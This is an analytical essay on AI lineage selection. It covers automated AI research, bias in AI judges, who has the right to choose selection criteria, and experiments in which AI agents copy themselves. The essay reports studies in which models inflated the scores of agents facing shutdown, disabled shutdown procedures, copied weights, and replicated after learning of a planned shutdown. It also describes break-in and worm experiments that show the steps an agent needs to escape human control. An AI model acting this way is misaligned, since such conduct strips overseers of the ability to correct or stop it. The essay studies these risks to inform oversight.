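Anthropic decided how much of this evidence outsiders could see. It redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed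 it.

Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and concluded that the threshold had apparently been crossed, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR can dispute Anthropic's judgment but cannot overrule it, because Anthropic writes the threshold, judges whether its models have reached it, and controls most of the evidence.

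### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

How safely people could hand over more decisions depends partly on how well AI systems make them. AI systems are now very good at making decisions in experiments with a measurable result. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, in which it must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model being tested chooses what to change, times the result, and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

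Anthropic found a similar trend in its own researchers' work. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model in 51% of cases and those of the best April 2026 model in 64%. These figures show improvement between models, but they don't show that models have better judgment than researchers in general, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had erred.

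Results are much worse when no experiment can quickly show which choice was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They scored each proposal alone, discussed disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and on which the researchers were confident.

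The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 matched the researchers' choice in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did so in only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question and too little to its other merits.

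Greater general ability has not solved the problem so far. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

The speed test checks a model's choices against measured running times, while TASTE compares them with expert opinion, which may be wrong. A model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally have better judgment than they do, but nobody can yet tell when. Decisions about which lineages are safe to continue often resemble the choices in TASTE more than those in the speed test. Under a rule that lets AI choose wherever it performs well, AI would therefore take over the search for capability long before it took over judging safety.

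### When AI systems judge each other

An AI judge can also favor some candidates for reasons unrelated to quality. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked language models to evaluate summaries of news articles. The models rated their own summaries higher than others, even where human judges saw no difference in quality. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from other texts 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing better, the models favored it more.

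The preference can extend to AI-written text in general. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues gave models pairs of products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and one by a language model. The models picked the option described by AI more often than human raters did. The human ratings help show whether the AI-written descriptions might simply have been better, but there were few raters, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

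*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino et al., 2026) tested how models act when another AI agent faces shutdown. In some scenarios, a model had to evaluate an agent that would be shut down if it scored badly, and models sometimes inflated the score. In other scenarios, they disabled the shutdown procedure or copied the agent's weights. No one had told the models to protect other agents, and they did so more for agents that had cooperated with them before. The results show that a developer can't assume an AI judge is indifferent to whether the agent it evaluates survives. They don't show how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke it.

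A slight bias is enough to change which lineage survives. Suppose two lineages are equally good and equally large, but the judge gives one about 22% more new runs per member than the other. After 20 generations, the favored lineage makes up 98% of the population. Someone who checked only one generation's decisions would probably see nothing unusual.

This problem also affects the evidence about AI research, because Claude models judged both Anthropic's comparison of next steps and the success of its coding sessions. If they favor Claude's work, the figures are too high. Using a panel of judges from different companies would reduce a preference for one model family, but not a preference for AI-written text that all the judges share.

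### Proposing, scoring and allotting

An AI system can take part in selection by proposing descendants, scoring them, or allocating resources to them. People have different opportunities to correct its mistakes in each role.

A system that proposes descendants writes new code or suggests an experiment. In one project Anthropic describes, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week, though the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Had the agents proposed bad methods, those methods would have scored low under the rules, and people could have ignored them.

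A system that scores descendants determines what the people in charge learn about them. An AI reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for faults before the changes can be merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, so it adds protection. But if people relied on it alone, they would have no independent way to notice the faults it missed. Wrongful rejections of good variants are even harder to notice, because a variant that never runs produces no evidence that it was good.

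A system that allots resources acts directly on the scores. In Harris's model, whoever distributes computing power sets fitness, so an agent in this position could favor its own lineage even if the scores were accurate. The side experiment with HyperAgents gave an AI this role on a small scale by letting one agent's code choose the parents for the whole archive, though people kept control of the evaluation and the total budget.

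Human control depends most on who scores the variants and who allocates computing power. As long as people score variants independently and control computing power, they can easily reject a bad proposal. If AI systems do both, people see only the surviving variants and the scores other AI systems gave them, so a mistaken or biased standard can shape many generations before anyone notices.

Agents that only make proposals can still weaken human control if they make too many for people to examine. According to The Rundown AI, by October 2026 agents at OpenAI worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Reviewers who can't keep up have to trust summaries or samples, and an agent that writes the summary then influences the decision.

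Formal authority can stay with a person throughout this change. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer could refuse, but would have had to spend time on the repair to judge it independently. A company could measure how much control its engineers still have by mixing harmless but faulty changes in with the ones that agents submit, and counting how many of the faulty ones the engineers approve.

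## What would give anyone the right to choose the criteria

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others, which is different from the power to make it. Developers hold most of the power to decide which AI lineages continue. Whether they also have the right to decide depends on questions that philosophers first asked about governments.

### What measurement leaves open

Suppose a developer has two lineages of agents and enough computing power to continue only one. Out of every 1,000 tasks, the capable lineage completes 900 and seriously harms a bystander in four, for example by deleting a stranger's medical records. The cautious lineage completes 700 and does such harm in one. The tests are reliable, and nobody disputes the figures.

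Choosing the capable lineage means 200 more completed tasks and three more harms per 1,000. People should prefer the cautious lineage only if they think preventing one such harm is worth more than about 67 completed tasks. Further tests could make the figures more precise, but they can't show how many tasks preventing a harm is worth. The completed tasks benefit users, while the harms fall on bystanders, who lose their records without having had any part in the choice.

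Other criteria conflict too. An agent that obeys every instruction will obey harmful ones, so more obedience can mean less caution. Publishing an agent's code and weights lets outsiders inspect it, but also lets anyone remove its safeguards. A developer who combines capability, caution, obedience and openness in one score has to decide how much each counts. *Self-governing systems* (2025), an article by researchers in engineering and political science, warns that if four factors matter and a metric captures two, decision-makers may control those two and neglect the others.

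### Consent, fairness, accountability and results

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so no one can come under another's political power without consenting to it. *Self-governing systems* requires consent to be informed, meaningful and revocable. Users who know an agent's risks and can stop using it may have given such consent, but bystanders have not.

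David Hume's "Of the Original Contract" (1748) gives a reason to doubt that bystanders consent to the selection criteria by continuing to deal with hospitals and banks that use AI agents. Hume rejected a similar argument, that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He compared a peasant too poor to leave with someone who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

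If consent from everyone is impossible, a fair procedure might be enough. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls pointed out that when there is no independent standard for the right result, a fair procedure can make its result fair, as in a series of fair bets. Choosing among lineages differs from such bets because there are reasons for and against each lineage. A coin toss would favor neither side, but it would ignore the harms.

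Accountability concerns what happens after the decision. *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788), usually attributed to James Madison, argues that governments need controls, above all dependence on the people, because neither rulers nor the people they rule are angels. A developer's managers answer to its owners, and to courts if they break the law, but bystanders cannot vote them out.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an authority normally has a claim to be obeyed if people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. Following a pharmacist's advice on doses is a simple case. Raz's account works well when people agree on the goal, but supporters of the two lineages disagree about which result is better.

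### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, starts from this kind of disagreement. Alignment means making AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, and Gabriel sees the task as finding a fair way to choose principles among people who will go on disagreeing. He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and argument alone. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose one group's values on people who reasonably reject them, and could become a form of domination.

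Gabriel considers three ways to do this. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are the main candidate, since some people defend them on religious grounds and others because they reduce suffering. But rights not to be harmed, which have the widest support, rule out certain actions without ranking the rest, so they might forbid both lineages or neither. A right to health care would give more guidance, because completed tasks could include medical ones, but fewer people accept such rights.

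The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, open to human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Someone who might turn out to be a bystander has a reason to prefer the cautious lineage. That reason weakens if the extra 200 tasks would help people even worse off than the bystanders.

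The third is to add up individual views by voting or a similar method. With two lineages, a vote produces a winner unless it is a tie. Suppose the developer adds a third lineage that is more open than the others, and three equally large groups rank them as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capable | Cautious | Open |
| 2 | Cautious | Open | Capable |
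| 3 | Open | Capable | Cautious |

If two of three groups prefer the capable lineage to the cautious one, two prefer the cautious one to the open one, and two prefer the open one to the capable one, then whichever lineage wins, a majority would rather have another. If the developer holds a vote between two lineages and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third wins, so whoever sets the order determines the result. Gabriel cites theorems showing that every method of combining rankings must violate some mild condition of reasonableness.

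### Developers, experts and customers

The developer can claim the right to choose because it owns the lineages. Locke held that people come to own what they mix their labor with, at least where enough and as good remains for others. The developer built both lineages and pays for the computers, so an outsider who ordered it to run one of them would be taking control of its property.

But ownership does not usually include a right to endanger others. A factory's owners may decide what to produce, but not how much smoke their neighbors breathe. The developer also did not do all the labor. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collective Constitutional AI* that developers train language models on text by people who have no meaningful say in the result. The developer can reply that it will accept legal limits and pay for any harm, and asks only to choose freely within those limits.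 This is a good case for letting owners make most decisions, but it leaves open who should set the limits.

Technical experts can claim to understand the lineages best. In the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, although only a trained navigator knows how to steer. But a navigator's skill doesn't include knowing where the passengers want to go. Similarly, an expert can estimate that the capable lineage causes four harms per 1,000 tasks without any special knowledge of how many completed tasks are worth one harm.

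The experts could rightly answer that nobody can fully separate the two jobs, because someone has to decide which deletions count as serious and which rare cases to test before there are any figures to discuss. The experts will therefore have some influence over values whatever the formal arrangement. They can make that influence easier to challenge by publishing these decisions and showing how the figures would change under different ones.

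Leaving the choice to customers avoids giving it to any single group. Each customer can judge what an agent is worth for a particular job, and a disappointed customer can withdraw consent by leaving. But customers' influence depends on how much they spend. A hospital chain that spends $5 million a year on agents has as much influence as 50,000 people who spend $100 each, and a bystander who buys nothing has none. When there is only enough computing power for one lineage, customers who preferred the other have no alternative unless a rival offers something similar.

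Gabriel also doubts that people's choices reveal what AI should do. People sometimes choose things that harm them, want to restrict or hurt others, or expect little because they have never had much. A defender of markets could reply that the law can correct the worst of this by making developers pay for harm to bystanders. The price of the capable lineage would then reflect the damage it does. But a court or legislature would have to put a value on a deleted medical record, so the market would depend on a public decision.

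### Governments and international bodies

A national government can claim to act for bystanders as well as users. In a democracy, voters can remove it, courts can review what it does, and its rules bind every developer in the country. None of the private claimants can offer all of this.

But governments can be oppressive, and they have interests of their own. A government that buys agents for its police may value the agents' obedience more than the people whom the police watch do. Gabriel argues that governing a territory cannot by itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Even a good government represents only its own citizens, while the developer's agents may delete records abroad. Those who want governments to choose the criteria can answer that constitutions and courts restrain abuse, and that treaties can deal with harm across borders. This answer is persuasive only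 where courts are independent and such treaties exist.

An international body could represent people in every country that the agents affect, and Gabriel thinks a global technology may need global principles. But international agreement on such principles is limited. Gabriel cites a study by Jobin and colleagues, which found that 84 documents on AI ethics converged on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Private industry had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

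An international body would also be further from voters than a national government, and its members might not be democracies. Its supporters could limit it to a few prohibitions that nearly all countries agree on. It might then forbid lineages that cause more than two serious harms per 1,000 tasks and let others choose among the permitted ones. That limit would exclude the capable lineage. It would still need a justification, and countries that suffer most of the harm might want a lower limit.

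### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court over limits on the use of Claude. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, had used Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department demanded in fall 2025 that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors would "never hold any veto power" over the Department.

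Anthropic refused the Department's terms two days later. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

The government's case rests largely on accountability. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by MeriTalk, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company". Unlike a president, Anthropic's managers cannot be voted out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the Department makes military decisions, but replied that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values and that others are beyond what the technology can do safely.

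Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. That may be a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not give a company the right to set surveillance policy. Anthropic has a stronger case when it claims only the right to decide what it will not sell. That right is compatible with the government's right to buy from someone else. The California court accepted that the Department is free to choose its vendor, but on August 27 it ruled against the government, finding that the measures went far beyond that choice and punished Anthropic for its criticism.

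On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The government's lawyer had also warned at a hearing in May that Anthropic might add "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

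The California court had found that Anthropic cannot reach into a model once it is running in a national security system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". In the terms of the Price equation, a large customer can affect selection by choosing what to buy, but the developer still controls redesign, so a customer who needs up-to-date agents depends on the developer's judgment.

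The majority also held that the developer's motives do not matter under this law. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If every supplier accepted them, the government would go from choosing among lineages to influencing the criteria by which all its suppliers develop them.

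Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The judges are deciding what two statutes and the Constitution allow. People under surveillance have a large stake in the restrictions but had no part in negotiating the contract.

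### Asking the public

Elections rarely turn on a question as specific as how cautious an AI agent should be. A developer or government could instead put the question to a representative sample of the public, which would include both users and bystanders. Two developers have tried something similar on a small scale:

| | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 |
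| Participants | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| Task | Propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts |
| Overlap with the company's own rules | About half of the concepts | About 80% agreement on rankings |

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to gather a public version through an online platform. Huang and colleagues report that participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. They removed duplicates, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant, leaving 275.

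They did not simply take the most popular statements. A program sorted the participants into two groups by their votes, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying its estimated rates of agreement:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

The cutoff was 0.723. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement with 98% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller has 89% support overall, but it scores 0.69 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

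This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the exercise is a kind of majority rule. The formula gives the smaller group considerable power to block a statement, but gives much less to a minority spread across both groups. If 5% of each group are disabled people who all reject a rule that everyone else accepts, the rule scores 0.90 and passes easily. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that alignment with majority values can impose serious burdens on minorities in this way.

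The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities than Anthropic's own. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. The project was an experiment, and the researchers kept control of the sorting, the cutoff and the wording. According to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the project led to one added principle, on respect for disability rights.

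OpenAI's exercise concerned its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a shared framework for training and evaluation, so changing it can alter the selection criteria for later models. In the exercise, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked answers by preference, and a language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The rankings differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

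Researchers and a language model turned these differences into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. The company said changes to the highest-ranking rules were less likely to succeed. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it acknowledged that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough.

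The 80% agreement shows that OpenAI's rules, at least as its own model interpreted them, were not far from what these people wanted. It doesn't show that OpenAI had the right to write them. A ruler is still unaccountable if the subjects agree with most decrees but can't change the others. OpenAI can reply that its reviewers had to consider dangers that participants could not see in single conversations, such as large-scale political manipulation. That justifies giving participants more information and time, and perhaps a company veto with published reasons, but it is a weaker justification for a veto that no one outside the company can challenge.

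Neither exercise asked people to make the kind of trade-off that separates the two lineages. Huang and colleagues let the model resolve conflicts between principles, and OpenAI's participants judged each behavior in isolation. A developer could have a panel hear from users, bystanders and experts, then ask it how many completed tasks would outweigh one serious harm. If the panel answered before seeing the lineages' figures, its members could not choose a number to help the lineage they already favored.

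### If the agents have interests

The agents themselves may have the most at stake, if they have interests at all, because one lineage will continue and the other will stop. If being stopped is bad for an agent, it seems wrong to ignore that just because the agent is not human. Gabriel leaves open whether the interests of nonhuman animals and other sentient beings should count in alignment.

*Self-governing systems* holds that human values have priority as long as AI systems are not persons. On this view, an AI system can be an agent, in that it makes choices, without having the moral standing of a person, and a rule that terminates it does not affect it as it would a person. The article accepts that AI systems could become persons, but says it is unclear what role they should then have in choosing the rules.

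Giving agents votes would create problems even if they had interests. A developer that can run a million copies of one agent could win any election by starting more copies. And since training shapes what agents ask for, their consent would prove little. But if agents do have interests, those could still deserve moral consideration without a vote. Children and animals cannot vote, and the law protects some of their interests through guardians and welfare rules. A guardian for the losing lineage could ask the developer to preserve its weights, as Anthropic has promised to do for its released models.

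### One criterion or many

So far the developer has had to choose one lineage. A society has many developers, and can impose a single criterion on all of them or let them use different ones.

A shared criterion can prevent a race between developers. Suppose two developers would each earn $3 billion if both continued cautious lineages, but $2 billion if both continued capable ones, because frequent harms would drive customers away from the whole industry. If only one continued a capable lineage, it would earn $4 billion and its rival $1 billion. Each developer earns more with a capable lineage whatever the other does, so both choose one and earn $2 billion. A rule requiring caution would leave both with $3 billion and cause fewer harms. The rule has to bind every developer, because an exempt one would continue a capable lineage and earn $4 billion.

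The argument for using a variety of criteria is that any one of them may have a flaw no one has noticed. Suppose each has a 10% chance of such a flaw. If all developers use the same criterion, there is a 10% chance that every lineage is affected. If ten developers use ten independent criteria, there is a 65% chance that at least one is flawed, but only one chance in ten billion that all are. Variety therefore helps when failures stay local, because people can switch to a lineage that works. But if a single bad lineage can harm everyone, using ten criteria instead of one raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 65%.

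In practice, selection criteria are not fully independent. Many developers use the same benchmarks, and models on Hugging Face changed in similar directions. A society could therefore have many groups selecting agents and still get little of the protection that varied criteria offer.

A single criterion also gives great power to whoever controls it. A government that could require every agent to be obedient might use the agents to watch its opponents and then to stay in office. *Self-governing systems* cites the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that every organization tends to end up run by a few people for their own benefit. The same danger arises when a company outgrows its rivals, so competition does not reliably prevent it.

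These considerations favor common limits on harms that spread to everyone, with developers free to choose their other criteria. All developers would have to meet the same standard for catastrophic risks, but one could breed agents for speed and another for careful explanation. The weakness of this arrangement is that someone has to decide which harms spread. A body with that authority could gradually extend it, so it would need narrow powers and outside review.

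Any of these decisions could be hard to reverse. The developer in the example could store the cautious lineage and return to it later, but after five years the developer's customers might have organized their work around capable agents, and the stored agents might not run on current software. Giving the cautious lineage even 5% of the computing power would keep it usable. Caution can also do permanent harm, since a patient may die waiting for a treatment that more capable agents would have found. Irreversibility therefore favors the cautious lineage only when the harm that lineage avoids is more permanent than the harm of waiting, or much greater.

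People not yet born cannot consent to the choice or vote against it, but they can inherit the means to change it. They would need working copies of both lineages, records of why one was chosen, and an institution with the authority to reopen the decision.

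## What happens if variants copy themselves without permission

The right to choose which lineages continue means little if the chooser can't stop the others. Operators can end a lineage today because its variants run on computers the operators own or rent. A variant that set up working copies of itself on other people's machines would escape that control, and so would its descendants. AI agents have done this in laboratory tests, mostly on easy targets and nearly always because they were told to.

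### What uncontrolled reproduction requires

An agent needs four abilities to start an evolving lineage outside human control. It must obtain computing power by renting it, persuading someone to provide it, or breaking into a computer. It must copy its weights and scaffold to the new machine and get them running. The copy must keep running while owners and security teams try to remove it. And it must pass on changes, so that later copies inherit whatever helped earlier ones survive or spread.

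An agent can have some of the abilities needed to copy itself without having the others. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to break into a computer and set up a language model there. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the computer in all 37 runs in which it accepted the task, but left a working model behind in only six.

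Copying alone is not evolution, because selection can act on copies only when they differ in ways that their descendants inherit. If a variant makes a thousand identical copies and defenders remove half of them, the remaining 500 are no better at surviving than the ones removed.

### Copies with and without their own weights

How dangerous a copy is depends on what it carries with it and whether it can change.

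| Kind of copy | What has to move | How people could stop it | What selection can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy with its own weights | Weights and scaffold, often many gigabytes | Find every copy; a defense that works on one should work on all | Nothing, if all copies are identical |
| Altered copy with its own weights | The same, plus its changes | Find every copy, perhaps with a new defense for each variant | Weights, scaffold and memory |
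| Scaffold that calls a company's model | A few small text files | The company refuses its requests | Only the scaffold and memory |

The third kind is by far the easiest to copy. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on agents built with the free software OpenClaw, puts the files that define such an agent at about 50 kilobytes. The weights of the largest model that Air and colleagues copied take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. The rest of the OpenClaw software is public, so a copy can download it.

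Such an agent is vulnerable because it depends on someone else's model. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) left out models that run only on company servers because the original and the copy would both stop if the company shut down its server. But the company would first have to recognize the agent's requests. According to the essay, providers together process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and a successful agent would try to blend in. An agent that lost access to one provider could also switch to another, or to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

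Small text files are also easy to change. One reader of the essay expects agents to ask themselves what changes would help them operate better, then start copies with those changes. Selection could therefore begin sooner among copied scaffolds than among copied weights, although the company would still determine how capable the scaffolds' underlying model was. The essay's author agrees that evolution is a concern but points out that many lineages go extinct and much depends on how the average altered copy compares with its parent.

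### Copying when access comes free

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave 32 AI systems access to a second computing environment and told them to replicate, without instructions on how to do it. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy, with its own model and scaffold, answered queries. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once.

The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are rough because each model had only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

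The second environment was a container, a walled-off part of the same physical server, so the systems did not have to find a machine, break into it or hide from its owner. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* makes a similar criticism of an earlier study by the Fudan group, in which two models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, but only to a separate filesystem. The critique also finds gaps in that study's statistics.

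OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached more reassuring conclusions by testing parts of the process, as their models completed only a few of the subtasks. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) also tests the parts separately, checking whether models can obtain resources, get weights out of a company's systems, install a model on new computers, and keep it running there. On 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That measure is generous for a long process, since an agent with a 50% chance at each of four steps and no retries would complete all four only about 6% of the time.

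The institute's own measure of replication ability, which Air and colleagues cite, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Copying after a break-in

In an experiment by Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research, the agent also had to break into the target computer. It had to find a security flaw in a web application, use it to gain control of the computer running the application, and install a working language model and scaffold there. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

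| Model | Refused the task | Working copies when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 33% | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 62% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
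| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 16 of 48 (33%) |

For the Claude models, nearly all the improvement came after the break-in, because even Opus 4 took control of the target every time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably do better on targets this easy.

A lineage also needs copies that can make copies. In most runs, the researchers saved a successful copy, restarted it and gave it a new target. Excluding refusals, copies of the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of such attempts at the second step and 6% at the third. If an agent had only one try at each step, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three, but a copy that fails can try again. In one chain that needed no restarts, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the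 researchers stopped it.

The tests were easier than real conditions. The prompt named the target. Each target had one simple flaw, stored the login details the agent needed, and had no firewall or intrusion detection. Each also had enough free storage for the weights and the GPUs, the specialized chips that large models usually run on. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results at companies with even moderate monitoring.

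A larger experiment removed some of these simplifications. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and directed it with an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU. They released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, including office computers and household devices, which they had given common security weaknesses. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and one line of copies reached seven generations.

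Only machines with suitable GPUs received the model. Copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines, so removing a few GPU machines could have disabled many copies at once. The researchers chose not to give the worm any way to hide. Hiding might have helped it last longer in a defended network, but the experiment did not test that.

Guan and colleagues' worm adapted to its targets without evolving. It made a separate plan for each machine, and it read published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended. Individual agents did this learning, and the successful ones did not pass on a better model or scaffold to their copies.

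### Copies on household devices

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap devices such as internet-connected ovens and television boxes. Such a population would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off, though it might take days to double.

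In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) reports that a model with 26 billion parameters, split across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, ran at only 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, 10,000 tokens, a modest amount of work for an agent, would take about seven hours.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a separate test of spread in which the researchers placed a worm in a simulated network of eight devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which is too large to run on such devices, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

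Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the target devices required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the complaint that the model controlling the agents ran elsewhere. If so, the test showed that an AI can direct a worm, but not that the worm could survive on the devices alone. Saxton notes that the researchers call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

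When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes are a form of inheritance, but the improvement alone does not show selection, because later copies could benefit from the notes even if every copy left the same number of descendants. Selection would favor better notes if they helped the copies that wrote them spread faster.

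### Whether agents copy themselves unprompted

Most of these experiments measured whether agents can replicate when told to. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* stresses that Palisade tested the ability to replicate, not the propensity. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote in their reply to Boudry that AI systems have already replicated "without explicit prompting", citing Pan and colleagues. That happened in an extra scenario, in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people planned to shut it down and copied itself, but in the main result the researchers had told all 11 successful systems to replicate.

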